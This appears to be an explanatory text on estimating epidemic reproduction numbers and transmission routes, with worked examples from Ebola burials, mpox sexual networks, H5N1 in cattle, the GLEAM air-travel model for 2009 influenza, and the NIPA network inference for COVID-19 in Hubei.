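Suppose Ebola cases are growing by 0.03 a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that patients infect others in life exactly 10 days after their own infection, and that their burials infect others after exactly 20 days. R_life and R_burial are the average numbers of people a patient infects by each route. At this growth rate, the number of people who caught Ebola 10 days ago was e^(−0.3), or 74%, of today's number, and 20 days ago it was e^(−0.6), or 55%. Today's infections all come from those two groups, so

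R_life × e^(−0.3) + R_burial × e^(−0.6) = 1

This is the renewal equation again, with only two possible generation intervals. It has two unknowns, so many combinations satisfy it.

| Share of today's infections that happen at burials | R | R once every burial is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Half | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| All | 1.82 | 0 |

All three epidemics produce the same case curve. R is higher when burials cause a larger share of infections, because the average generation time is then longer. Safe burials have no effect on the first epidemic but end the other two. In this example, safe burials alone stop the growth if burials cause more than 26% of current infections.

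### Ebola transmission after death

Weitz and Dushoff (2015), in *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, made this argument with a more realistic model. They added a compartment to the SEIR model for people who have died of Ebola and can still infect others. The reproduction number then has two parts:

R0 = β_I × T_I + f × β_D × T_D

Here β_I and β_D are the transmission rates from the living and the dead, T_I is the number of days a living patient is infectious, T_D is the number of days a body is infectious, and f is the share of patients who die. They fixed the quantities that earlier research had narrowed down: 11 days between infection and infectiousness, 6 infectious days, and 70% mortality. They set the growth rate at 1/21 per day, about the rate they measured in Liberia in the summer of 2014. The table gives three of their fits, all of which assume that bodies stay infectious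 for four days. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| β_I | β_D | Share of R0 due to post-death transmission | R0 | R0 without post-death transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 27% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 58% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 87% | 2.3 | 0.3 |

There is little uncertainty about R0, which an ordinary SEIR model estimates at 1.95, but much more about what burial teams could achieve. With safe burials alone, the first epidemic would keep growing, the second would shrink slowly and the third would collapse. Weitz and Dushoff repeated the exercise with case counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone up to the end of August 2014, and in each country several mixes of the two routes fitted equally well.

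An ordinary SEIR model includes burials implicitly, because modellers fit its transmission rate to all cases, however people caught the disease. Weitz and Dushoff note that an influential projection of September 2014, which gave the epidemic the potential to exceed a million cases by mid-January without intervention, treated burials this way. Such a model places burial infections too early unless the modeller also lengthens the infectious period, and so it underestimates R0. Weitz and Dushoff also tested the possibility that survivors stay infectious for longer than the patients who die, in which case burial infections would not be the late ones. A larger share of post-death transmission still implied a higher R0.

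### Evidence that separates the routes

The most direct evidence on how often people catch Ebola from the dead comes from asking patients about their contacts. Of 701 Ebola patients whom investigators traced early in the West African epidemic, 67 reported contact with someone who had died of the disease but with no living patient, and 148 reported both. The share infected by the dead is 10% if it includes only the 67, and 31% if it includes all 215. The true share could lie outside this range, because many people can catch Ebola at a single funeral and patients may not know or say whom they touched. In an earlier model of the 1995 outbreak in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, post-death transmission accounted for two thirds of R0.

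Contact tracing also slightly understates the contribution of burials to R0 while an epidemic is growing, because the people buried today caught the disease when there were fewer cases. In the simplified example, burials that cause half of today's infections account for 57% of R.

Using the range of 10% to 30%, Weitz and Dushoff estimated that ending post-death transmission would prevent 0.2 to 1 infections per patient, depending on how fast the epidemic was growing. That is a large benefit, but it probably would not have stopped the epidemic in Liberia by itself. Under their assumptions, safe burials alone would stop an epidemic growing at 1/21 per day only if burials caused about half of current infections.

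The time between one person's infection and the infection of someone they infect could also help, because burial infections come later, but for Ebola the difference is small. With the periods that Weitz and Dushoff assumed, this interval averages 17 days for infections from living patients and 21 days for infections from the dead, and individual intervals have a standard deviation of about eight days. If burials accounted for 30% of infections instead of 10%, the overall average would be only 0.8 days longer, and investigators would need several hundred pairs to detect that difference.

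An intervention aimed at a single route is more informative, provided nothing else changes at the same time. If burial teams reached one district a month before its neighbour, the difference in growth between the two would indicate how much burials had contributed. Burial practices improved in West Africa after August 2014, and Weitz and Dushoff mention the belief that this helped reduce transmission. But care for the sick was changing in the same months, so the decline in transmission does not show how much safe burials contributed.

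### Mpox and the number of partners

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a viral disease that people in West and Central Africa had mostly caught from animals. Before 2022, estimates of its R0 were below 1, even among people who had not had the smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox. Patients infected about 10% of their unvaccinated household members, and the longest known chain of transmission had seven generations. In May 2022, cases rose quickly in Europe and North America, mostly among young men who had not been to Africa. *Epidemiology of Early Monkeypox Virus Transmission in Sexual Networks* (2022) reports that interviews with 45 patients in England suggested spread through international sexual networks of gay and bisexual men.

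The interviews suggested a route but did not explain why the virus was spreading so well. It might have evolved, for example, or spread more easily because smallpox vaccination had ended. In *Heavy-tailed sexual contact networks and monkeypox epidemiology in the global outbreak, 2022*, Endo, Murayama and colleagues (2022) found that they could explain the spread without any such change. They used British surveys in which people, including 409 men who have sex with men, reported how many sexual partners they had. Most of the men had few partners, but a small number had very many. In the fitted distribution, the top 1% of men with any partner had at least about 20 in three weeks.

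A few men with many partners can raise R a great deal. Suppose that, out of 100 men, 90 have one partner in three weeks, nine have five and one has 20, and that an infectious man has a 30% chance of infecting each partner. A man picked at random has 1.55 partners on average and would infect 0.47 of them. But men with more partners are more likely to catch the virus, so the average infected man has 3.6 partners besides the one who infected him, and he infects 1.08 of them. If the man with 20 partners had five instead, R would fall from 1.08 to 0.43.

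Endo and colleagues simulated outbreaks using the survey data and a range of transmission probabilities, since nobody had yet measured the real one. If the probability was 10% per partner, as in households, a man who had caught mpox through sex had a 20% chance of starting an outbreak of at least 728 cases, the size of the outbreak at the time. The chance was 0.02% for a random member of the general population who had caught it some other way. Countries outside the virus's usual range had recorded only about 100 imported cases before May 2022, which together would have had about a 2% chance of starting an outbreak that large. The virus could therefore have been capable of causing such an outbreak for years without reaching the men who would spread it.

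Using data up to 31 May 2022, they predicted that an outbreak of at least 10,000 cases among men who have sex with men was almost certain without interventions or changes in behaviour. They also predicted that sustained spread through heterosexual networks was unlikely, although up to 3,000 cases might occur there after many introductions. Later data agreed with both predictions. By 10 August, there were more than 30,000 cases worldwide, and 97.2% of the patients for whom this was recorded were men who have sex with men. The first prediction was fairly easy to get right, because 728 cases reach 10,000 in fewer than four doublings. The second was riskier, since many people feared that mpox would spread in the general population.

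The evidence for this explanation has limits. Endo and colleagues applied the answers of 409 British men to the whole world and left out clusters of people who mostly choose partners within the same group. They acknowledged that denser groups of heterosexual people might sustain transmission and described their estimates of R0 as qualitative. Later evidence from virus genomes gave the explanation some independent support. *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* found that mpox clusters were similar in size to HIV clusters, and that a network with a few highly connected people could explain the city's epidemic.

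Endo and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate how much non-sexual routes contribute. If people who catch mpox without sex rarely pass it back into the sexual network, then during exponential growth the share of such cases approaches the non-sexual R divided by the sexual R. In World Health Organization data up to August, 8.5% of patients with information on sexual encounters did not report one. If all of them had caught mpox in other ways, the non-sexual R would exceed 1 only if the sexual R exceeded about 12. This is a rough check because the information was missing for many patients.

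### Two explanations for the decline

Mpox cases peaked in most of the affected countries between late June and mid-August 2022. By then, men who have sex with men were changing their behaviour and some were getting vaccinated. *Modeling the Impact of Sexual Networks in the Transmission of Monkeypox virus* (Spicknall, Pollock and colleagues, 2022) simulated how changes in behaviour might affect transmission. In the model, one-time encounters made up less than 3% of partnerships on a given day but caused about half of transmission. Reducing them by 40% lowered the share of men who caught mpox by between 20% and 31%.

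The epidemic could also have declined without these changes. Murayama, Pearson and colleagues (2023), in *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes*, point out that the men with the most partners catch the virus first and then become immune. In their model, with transmission probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% per partner, cases start to fall once 0.15%, 0.43% and 0.74% of men who have sex with men have had mpox. If all these men had the same number of partners, cases would start to fall at the same values of R0 only after 55%, 78% and 85% had been infected. Most countries' epidemics peaked when between 0.15% and 0.47% of these men had had mpox, and most American states' when between 0.11% and 0.24% had.

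The match is impressive but does not rule out the other explanation. The transmission probability was unknown, and the observed peaks fit the model if that probability was between 10% and 20%. Murayama and colleagues also found that epidemics that started later peaked at a lower level, as one would expect if men had more time to take precautions. They call for better data to separate the causes. We can't separate them from the peak alone, just as we can't tell from Ebola's early growth whether infections happened at bedsides or at burials.

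### How the mpox forecasts of 2022 performed

Most short-term forecasts of mpox did not model the route of transmission. Bleichrodt, Dahal and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time forecasting the trajectory of monkeypox outbreaks*, fitted one or two overlapping growth curves to the last ten weeks of cases and extended them by four weeks. This assumes that behaviour will not change substantially. In the week of 28 July 2022, their top-ranked model's median forecast for the United States was 4,839 new cases in four weeks. A week later it was 33,042, with a 95% interval from 21,005 to 55,554, and a week after that it was 6,058. The second forecast was far too high, since the country had recorded only 29,921 cases in total by the end of 2022, according to Charniga, Madewell and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting and Forecasting the 2022 U.S. Mpox Outbreak*.

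Such swings are more likely to have come from small irregularities in the latest counts, which strongly affect a curve fitted near a peak, than from behaviour, which could hardly have changed enough in a week. American reporting was irregular that summer, and some health departments submitted many cases at once, which produced artificial spikes. Over the first eight weekly forecasts, the top-ranked model's 95% intervals covered 72% of American outcomes, or 56% with data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They covered all outcomes in Germany and Spain, where cases had peaked earlier. Coverage was generally better during the decline.

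Charniga and colleagues made forecasts inside the CDC with a renewal model. They later compared its one-week forecasts from eight dates with those of a simple statistical model, and the renewal model had the better weighted interval score in every phase except the early one. At first they had to rely on serial intervals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the virus had mostly spread within households. In June they switched to a British estimate of 9.8 days from 17 pairs of patients, and in October to an American estimate of 7.0 days from 40 pairs. At a growth rate of 0.05 a day, and with intervals of fixed length, going from 9.8 to 7.0 days lowers R from 1.63 to 1.42. If growth continues at that rate, the one-week forecast is the same with either interval, because cases multiply by 1.42 in a week.

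A retrospective comparison also suggests that short-term forecasts can be made without knowing the route of transmission. Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, tested twelve models on forecasts of one to four weeks. While cases were rising, standard statistical models did best most often, and combinations of growth curves did best afterwards. None of the twelve represented sexual networks or changes in behaviour, so the test does not show whether a model that included them would have done better around the peak.

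### When an unknown route harms a two-week forecast

A short-term forecast doesn't require knowing the routes of transmission as long as growth continues at the same rate. In the burial example, infections multiply by e^(0.03 × 14) = 1.52 in two weeks, regardless of how people catch Ebola. The mix of routes matters when something changes one of them. Suppose every burial is safe from today. After two weeks, a forecast of continued growth will be 23% too high if burials had been causing 10% of infections, twice the true number if they had been causing 30%, and four times the true number if they had been causing half.

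These figures are for infections, and reported cases respond later. For Ebola in Sierra Leone, the incubation period and reporting delay added up to about two weeks, so a change made today would barely affect the cases reported over the next two weeks. A change made during the past two weeks is a bigger problem for the forecast, because it will affect those reports but is not yet visible in the counts. It will be visible in the case curve too late to help, but a modeller who knows about the change and the approximate mix of transmission routes can allow for it.

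The mix of transmission routes can also change without any intervention. In *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus*, Miura, Leung and colleagues (2026) studied a variant that emerged in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in late 2023 and spreads through sexual and household contact. In their model, they kept R0 at 1.31 while raising the risk of transmission within households from 10% to 49% and lowering the risk between sexual partners. The share of the population that eventually caught mpox rose from 9.1% to 62%, and the sexual share of infections fell from 89% to 32%. Sexual transmission slows once the people with many partners are immune, but household transmission can continue among everyone else.

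Since this shift takes months in the model, it would have little effect on most two-week forecasts. Health departments could detect it by recording patients' ages and numbers of partners as well as counting cases. In the main scenario, newly infected adults have an average of 2.6 partners at the start and 1.6 later, and a growing proportion of patients are children. These are projections under assumed conditions. Miura and colleagues did not fit the epidemic's course to case counts, but the projected ages closely matched those of patients in the mining town of Kamituga.

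### H5N1 in dairy cattle

A route of transmission can remain uncertain for a long time even when investigators can run experiments, as with the bird flu virus H5N1. American officials first detected the virus in dairy cattle in March 2024, and by 30 September 2025, 771 herds had tested positive in California alone. Infected cows shed large amounts of virus in their milk, and the virus survives for hours on milking machines. *Risk posed by the HPAI virus H5N1* therefore considers milk and milking the main route between cows, and cites experiments that favour this route over the respiratory one.

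Later experiments complicate this explanation. In *Mammary Gland Tropism and Milk-Mediated Transmission of H5N1 in Dairy Cattle*, a tiny dose of virus placed directly in the udder was enough to infect a cow, but healthy cows stayed uninfected through 14 days of repeated exposure to contaminated milking equipment. *Mammary and respiratory infection of sheep with H5Nx clade 2.3.4.4b viruses* concludes from such results that shared equipment is not the primary and sole driver of spread. Equipment could still be one route among several, since even rare transmission could matter in a large herd milked every day. *Surveillance on California dairy farms reveals multiple possible sources of H5N1* adds that airborne infection remains possible, because milking can release droplets of contaminated milk.

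The spread between farms is easier to explain. In a federal survey of affected herds up to August 2024, more than half of the farms had received new cattle in the 30 days before the first signs of illness, and more than 45% kept moving cattle off the farm after signs appeared. A third shared vehicles with other farms. Records of these movements could help forecast which farms the virus will reach next, even if the route from cow to cow remains unknown. A farmer could not use them to decide whether to spend money on disinfecting the milking machines or on cleaning the air.

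## Influenza A(H1N1), 2009: fitting a global model through air travel

Travel records can help estimate how fast a disease is spreading when case counts are unreliable. In spring 2009, a new influenza virus, A(H1N1), spread from Mexico worldwide. By 19 July, 142 countries had confirmed 137,232 cases, but Mexico had detected only a small fraction of its cases. In *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers*, Lipsitch, Lajous and colleagues (2009) estimated the true number in Mexico from infections among American, British, Spanish and Canadian visitors, which were better documented. Applying the visitors' infection rate to Mexican residents gave at least 113,000 to 375,000 cases in April, perhaps a hundred to a thousand times the confirmed number.

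In 2009, the share of cases that health departments found changed over time, because they tested more people after the alarm was raised and fewer once there were too many cases to handle. This distorted the growth rate in the case counts, which constant under-reporting would not have done. Balcan, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Seasonal transmission potential and activity peaks of the new influenza A(H1N1)*, therefore ignored the Mexican counts and fitted their model to the dates on which the virus first appeared in other countries. Those countries were watching for sick travellers from Mexico, and often recorded when their symptoms began and where they had been.

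### The GLEAM model

The model, GLEAM (Global Epidemic and Mobility), is a metapopulation model of the whole world. It assigns every inhabited area to a nearby airport, which gives 3,362 regions in 220 countries. Every simulated day, a random number of people fly from each region to others, in proportion to the seats airlines offer on each route. Commuters also carry the virus between neighbouring regions, at rates based on data from 29 countries.

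In the model, everyone within a region is equally likely to meet everyone else. People who catch the virus become infectious after 1.1 days on average and stay infectious for 2.5 days. A third of them never have symptoms and are half as infectious as the others. Half of those with symptoms stop travelling.

Two runs of such a model with identical settings give different arrival dates for a country, because the first infected passenger to reach it may, by chance, fly a week earlier or later. The modellers therefore need many runs to find out which dates are likely.

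### Fitting R0 to arrival dates

Balcan and colleagues estimated R0 in five steps:

1. They started the epidemic near La Gloria, a Mexican village, on 18 February 2009, the place and date that official reports gave for the beginning of the outbreak.
2. They chose a value of R0 and simulated the epidemic 2,000 times.
3. For each of 12 countries, they recorded the date of the first case with symptoms in every run. The share of runs with a given date is the probability of that date. Cases without symptoms did not count, since nobody would have detected them.
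4. They looked up the probability of the date on which each country had actually found its first case, and multiplied the 12 probabilities. The product is the likelihood of this value of R0.
5. They repeated the procedure for other values of R0 and chose the one with the highest likelihood.

The following example has invented numbers and only two countries.

| R0 | Runs with the observed date, country A | Runs with the observed date, country B | Likelihood |
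|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 0.0006 |
| 1.75 | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 0.0030 |
| 2.00 | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 0.0004 |

With an R0 of 1.50, the simulated virus usually arrives later than the real one did, and with 2.00 it usually arrives earlier. The best of the three values is 1.75.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the arrivals are independent. If a country caught the virus from the United States, its arrival date would depend on the American one, so Balcan and colleagues used only countries that had received the virus directly from Mexico. They also lowered transmission in the model for Mexico between 24 April and 10 May, when the government had partly shut down public life to control the outbreak.

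The best estimate of R0 was 1.75, with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 1.88. This range assumes a mean generation interval of 3.6 days, which was uncertain. When Balcan and colleagues varied the infectious period from 1.1 to 4.0 days, the best estimate of R0 rose from 1.4 to 2.1. With a longer latent period of 2.5 days and an infectious period of 3 days, it was 2.3.

These estimates of R0 differ, but they imply nearly the same growth rate, r. In a model with a latent and an infectious stage, R0 = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period). Solving for r gives between 0.17 and 0.19 a day for every estimate, so cases double about every four days. Arrival dates, like case curves, therefore determine the growth rate but not R0. Their advantage over case curves is that they do so even when most cases go uncounted.

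### Forecasting the autumn peak

Influenza spreads less easily in summer, so a forecast for the autumn also had to account for the seasons. In GLEAM, transmission outside the tropics varies over the year and peaks in mid-January in the northern hemisphere. Balcan and colleagues estimated the size of the summer drop from the virus's arrival dates in the 93 countries it had reached by 18 June. In the best fit, transmission in midsummer was 60% to 70% of its level in the tropics. That left R in the northern hemisphere slightly above 1 even in July, so the epidemic would keep growing through the summer.

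The forecast, published on 10 September, was that the pandemic would peak between late September and late November, well before the usual influenza season of January to March. For the United States, the predicted range was 24 September to 9 November. Mass vaccination would start in October at the earliest, too late to prevent much of the wave. Calibrating the model took about a million simulated pandemics, equivalent to nearly four years of computing on a single processor.

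In *Real-time numerical forecast of global epidemic spreading* (2012), Tizzoni, Bajardi and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the original forecast, compared it with surveillance data from 48 countries in the northern hemisphere. The observed peak fell inside the forecast's 95% range in 42 of them. A 95% range should miss only two or three countries out of 48, so the ranges were probably a little too narrow, but in the other six countries the peak fell no more than two weeks outside the range. The model's central estimate was within two weeks of the observed peak in half of the countries and within four weeks in 95%.

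France, Switzerland and Hungary peaked before the predicted range, and Ukraine, Mongolia and Uzbekistan peaked after it. Local events that GLEAM leaves out could explain some of the errors. In France, cases dropped suddenly during a two-week school holiday, interrupting the autumn growth. Tizzoni and colleagues attribute a two-week delay in the French peak to this drop, but they also list France among the countries that peaked early, so it is unclear whether the French peak came earlier or later than predicted.

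Balcan and colleagues had called their projection a worst case because it assumed no new countermeasures. It is still fair to judge its peak dates as a forecast, because when Tizzoni and colleagues added the vaccination campaigns that countries actually ran, the simulated peaks moved by a day at most.

The forecast predicted the wave's early arrival better than the order in which countries would peak. The correlation between predicted and observed peak weeks was only moderate, at 0.48. Much of the success came from the estimate of the seasonal effect. With the much stronger summer drop typical of ordinary influenza, the model would have put most peaks at the beginning of 2010, about six weeks later.

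These forecasts are of arrival and peak dates weeks to months ahead, not case counts over the next two weeks. The model's case numbers were much less reliable than its dates. Balcan and colleagues projected that the epidemic would have reached 5% to 7% of Americans by 15 October if summer transmission was 60% of the tropical level, and 24% to 30% if it was 70%. Both 60% and 70% were within their best estimate of the seasonal effect.

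The share of people who eventually fell ill was also higher in the model than in most blood surveys and surveillance reports. One reason is that GLEAM has no households, schools or age groups. In reality, infected children share contacts, so the virus runs out of people to infect sooner than it would if everyone mixed with everyone else. Another reason is that about a third of people over 60 already had some immunity, which nobody knew when the forecast was made. Tizzoni and colleagues found that adding this immunity and refitting the model reduced the size of the simulated epidemic but hardly changed its timing.

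They also tested how much the forecast depended on the travel network. In one version, they kept only the 500 busiest airports, which carry about 80% of air traffic, and left out commuting. Even after they refitted the model to the same arrival dates, the peaks typically shifted by about three weeks, and those in Paris and Atlanta came 20 to 45 days earlier. In another, they removed all flights within Europe, which delayed European peaks by one to nine weeks.

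Both tests compared the reduced network's results with the full network's, not with the observed peaks. They show that the network strongly affects the forecast, but they do not measure how much accuracy it adds. A model that treats each country in isolation would not be a useful comparison here, because the virus would never leave Mexico, but it is useful for weekly influenza forecasts in countries that already have cases.

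### Effective distance

A simulation as large as GLEAM can reproduce a pandemic without showing which of its many components matter. In *Coming to an Airport Near You*, Angela McLean (2013) complained that most such studies had "yielded only tenuous insights". She was introducing a simpler approach. *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) replaced geographic distance with a distance based on air traffic.

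Let P be the share of travellers leaving one place who go to another. The effective distance of that link is

d = 1 − ln P

If a tenth of travellers take the link, d = 1 + 2.3 = 3.3. If a hundredth do, d = 1 + 4.6 = 5.6. Less traffic means a greater distance, regardless of how far apart the places are on a map.

For a journey with stops, the distances of the legs add up, and the effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route. Suppose 1% of travellers from the outbreak city fly directly to a destination, which gives a distance of 5.6. Half of the travellers from the city fly to a hub, from which 10% go on to the same destination. That route has a length of 1.7 + 3.3 = 5.0, so the virus is more likely to arrive through the hub. The distances can be added because the probabilities of successive legs multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.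 The 1 in the formula makes each additional stop lengthen the route.

The formula also reflects how an epidemic grows. Early on, the number of infected people at the origin is proportional to e^(rt), and the number who fly to a given place is proportional to P × e^(rt). If one place receives a tenth as many travellers as another, the epidemic must grow ten times as large before the same number of infected people fly there. This takes ln(10)/r, or 2.3/r, days, which is 13 days if r = 0.18 and 26 days if r = 0.09. A higher growth rate shortens the delay, but the epidemic still reaches the place with fewer travellers later.

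Brockmann and Helbing express this as

arrival time = effective distance / effective speed

The distance depends only on the travel network, while the speed depends on the disease and on how much people travel overall. The speed is about the same in every direction. If one country is at a distance of 8 and another at 12, the virus should take one and a half times as long to reach the second, whatever the disease. If it reaches the first on day 40, that gives the speed, and the forecast for the second is day 60.

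In a simulated pandemic that began in Hong Kong, effective distance accounted for 97% of the variation in arrival times, while distance in kilometres accounted for 34%. The simulation's equations left out most of the randomness of individual journeys, which made the relationship tidier than it would be in reality. In data from 140 countries on the 2009 pandemic, distance from Mexico in kilometres accounted for only 4% of the variation. Effective distance again had a clear linear relationship with arrival time, though with more scatter than in the simulation.

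The method can also find where an outbreak began, because the affected places form a rough circle in effective distance only when seen from the true origin. Brockmann and Helbing used the worldwide distribution of H1N1 cases in single weeks to correctly identify Mexico as the origin in weeks 24, 26 and 27 of 2009. By week 29, the method pointed to the United States, which had by then become a major source of further spread.

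Effective distance cannot predict how many people will fall ill. Brockmann and Helbing considered values of R0 from 1.4 to 2.9. In a simple SIR model, 51% of people eventually catch the disease at the lowest value and 93% at the highest, but the predicted order of arrival is the same at both extremes. An arrival also may not start an outbreak, since the first infected traveller may infect nobody.

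The definition is also limited to the most probable route to each place, though a virus can take several. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) extends it to all routes by treating the traveller's path as a random walk. In networks with few alternative routes, the two versions predict arrival times equally well.

### Outdated travel data and late detection

People fly less when they hear of an outbreak, so the travel data used to fit a model go out of date just when they are needed. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40% after the alert of late April 2009. Balcan and colleagues did not have these figures when they made their forecast. Tizzoni and colleagues added them later and got the same R0, because the drop delayed the first arrivals by less than three days on average.

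The effect was so small because the epidemic was growing exponentially. With 40% fewer travellers, the epidemic has to be 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as large to export the same number of cases. At a growth rate of 0.18 a day, it reaches that size in 2.8 days. In the simulations, even a permanent 90% cut in travel delayed arrivals by less than 20 days.

Errors in the total amount of travel therefore matter less than missing connections, as the test with 500 airports showed. But modellers may not need passenger numbers for every route. In *Block-Fitness Modeling of the Global Air Mobility Network*, Fischetti, Mancini and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the flows between airports from the total traffic of individual places and regions. Epidemics simulated with these flows closely matched those simulated with the real ones.

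The other objection is that countries may have missed their first cases. When Balcan and colleagues moved all 12 arrival dates a week earlier, the estimate of R0 rose from 1.75 to 1.87, with an interval from 1.73 to 2.01. The change is modest because the epidemic had been growing since February, and a week was a small part of that time. They also repeated the fit without some of the 12 countries, and the results stayed within the original interval. A start date in Mexico that was wrong by several weeks could cause a more serious error, since they tested only one week in either direction.

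The heavy computation is easier to avoid. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* (Wang and Wu, 2018) derived formulas that give arrival times with very little computing, and used them to estimate key parameters of the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic from public data.

### Estimating an outbreak from its exported cases

GLEAM's developers and their collaborators still use the model when local counts are incomplete. An outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 101 confirmed and 904 suspected cases by 22 May 2026. Epistorm, a group led by Northeastern University in Boston, knew of four infected travellers who had independently carried the virus out of the affected area, three to Kampala in Uganda and one to the Congolese city of Bukavu. The group simulated outbreaks of many sizes and kept those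 that exported a matching number of cases (*Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #2*, 2026).

The median estimate was 1,047 infections (90% interval 443 to 2,043) if health workers had detected every exported case, and 1,944 (1,056 to 3,224) if they had detected only half. The intervals are wide because the estimate is based on only four travellers. It also depends more directly on the amount of travel than the 2009 estimate of R0 did. Many people cross the border between Congo and Uganda informally, and travel data may miss them. If twice as many people travel as the model assumes, an outbreak half as large would export the same number of cases.

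The group also ranked the places most likely to receive the next exported case. *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #4* (2026) assigned 45% of the risk to Tanzania and 23% to South Sudan, excluding Rwanda and Burundi because their border policies were uncertain. These percentages are shares of the risk if a case is exported, so a health ministry in Tanzania could use them to decide where to screen travellers, but not to estimate how many patients to expect.

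## COVID-19 in Hubei, 2020: inferring the network from case counts

A model like GLEAM requires data on how many people travel from place to place. In early 2020, nobody knew these numbers precisely for Hubei, the Chinese province where doctors detected the first COVID-19 cases, and travel there changed abruptly on 24 January, when a lockdown stopped all non-urgent trips. Prasse and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands inferred the links between cities from case counts, without using travel data. They released their method, the Network Inference-based Prediction Algorithm (NIPA), on 12 February and published it in July, in *Network-inference-based prediction of the COVID-19 epidemic outbreak* (2020).

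### From case counts to linear equations

Hubei has 17 administrative cities, and NIPA covers all but one, which had almost no cases. The data are each city's daily newly reported cases from 21 January to 14 February, divided by its population. Prasse and colleagues replaced one outlier in Wuhan's counts and smoothed all the series with a moving average.

Each of the 16 cities has its own SIR model, with links to the other 15:

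Iᵢ(t+1) = (1 − γᵢ) · Iᵢ(t) + Sᵢ(t) · Σⱼ βᵢⱼ · Iⱼ(t)

Iᵢ and Sᵢ are the infectious and susceptible shares of city i's population, and γᵢ is its removal rate. The infection probability βᵢⱼ sets the strength of transmission from city j to city i, and βᵢᵢ sets it within city i. This gives 256 infection probabilities and 16 removal rates to estimate, all constant in the model.

The health authorities published the number of new cases but not the number of infectious people. Prasse and colleagues used new cases to approximate the number of infectious people, although this count leaves out everyone whom hospitals had not yet tested. As a result, the fitted removal rates are weak evidence of how long a patient stays infectious.

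With no data on removed people either, NIPA calculates their share of each city's population. It tries 50 candidate removal rates for each city, evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1. For each candidate rate γᵢ, the removed share starts at zero on 21 January and grows each day by γᵢ · Iᵢ, where Iᵢ is the infectious share. Everyone who is neither infectious nor removed is susceptible.

The infection probabilities are now the only unknowns, and the equation is linear in them. Each pair of successive days gives one such equation per city. With counts up to 30 January, a city has nine equations for its 16 unknowns, and with counts up to 14 February it has 24 equations.

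### Two networks that fit the same counts

A small example shows why even many equations may not determine the network. Suppose there are two cities, with infectious shares of 0.0100 and 0.0200. The next day, city 1's share is 0.0115. Its removal rate is 0.1, and 99% of its people are susceptible. Then

0.0115 = 0.9 × 0.0100 + 0.99 × (β₁₁ × 0.0100 + β₁₂ × 0.0200)

which simplifies to β₁₁ + 2β₁₂ = 0.2525. One solution is β₁₁ = 0.2525 and β₁₂ = 0, so that all infections in city 1 come from within. Another is β₁₁ = 0.0525 and β₁₂ = 0.1, in which case 79% of them come from city 2. Closing the road between the cities would achieve nothing in the first case and prevent most of city 1's new infections in the second.

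Another day of data doesn't show which solution is correct if both cities grow at the same rate. If city 2 also grows by 15%, to 0.0230, both solutions forecast a share of 0.0132 for city 1 on the third day. City 2 still has twice the infectious share of city 1, so the new equation again contains β₁₁ + 2β₁₂ and adds no information.

The two solutions give different forecasts only when the cities' curves diverge. If city 2's share falls to 0.0100 instead, the first solution still forecasts 0.0132 for city 1, while the second forecasts 0.0119. The next count would then help tell the solutions apart, but only after one of the forecasts had turned out wrong.

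### The penalty and the forecast

NIPA chooses among such solutions with the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a standard statistical method for problems with many unknowns and few data. For each city, it looks for infection probabilities between 0 and 1 that minimise

(sum of squared errors in the city's equations) + ρᵢ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ βᵢⱼ

The second term penalises links to other cities, and ρᵢ sets its strength. Infections within the city carry no penalty, because Prasse and colleagues expected them to dominate. In the two-city example, both solutions fit perfectly, but the first has a penalty of zero and the second a penalty of 0.1 × ρ. The LASSO therefore selects the first, although the counts contain no evidence against travel, because the penalty is lower when links are fewer and weaker. If ρ is large enough, all the links disappear and the city is modelled in isolation.

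The algorithm chooses the strength of the penalty, ρ, by cross-validation, trying 100 values for each candidate removal rate. It divides the city's equations into three parts, fits the infection probabilities to two and measures the error on the third, then repeats this until each part has been the test. It keeps the penalty with the lowest average error and refits the model to all the days. Finally, it keeps the removal rate with the lowest error. This takes 15,000 small fits per city. In at least two of the three rounds, the fit uses days later than those in the test, so the procedure selects for filling gaps in the record as well as for forecasting.

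To forecast, NIPA runs the 16 linked models forward from the last count, using each day's infectious shares in all the cities to calculate the next day's.

Prasse and colleagues compared NIPA's forecasts with those of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve fitted separately to each city's cumulative cases. NIPA was more accurate in nearly all forecasts one to four days ahead. It usually forecast too many cases, while the logistic curve usually forecast too few. This comparison can't show what the links contributed, because the lack of a network isn't the only difference between the logistic curve and NIPA. For example, the logistic curve has to level off as steeply as it rose, and it doesn't account for people or governments responding to the epidemic.

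In the February preprint, Prasse and colleagues also forecast future case counts, predicting that Wuhan's cumulative total would rise from 19,826 cases on 12 February to 24,052 on 16 February. On 13 February, officials began to report infections diagnosed from chest scans, and the counts jumped in a way that no model of transmission could have anticipated. In their later tests, Prasse and colleagues used only the counts based on genetic tests, which were available until 14 February.

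### Forecasting without the true network

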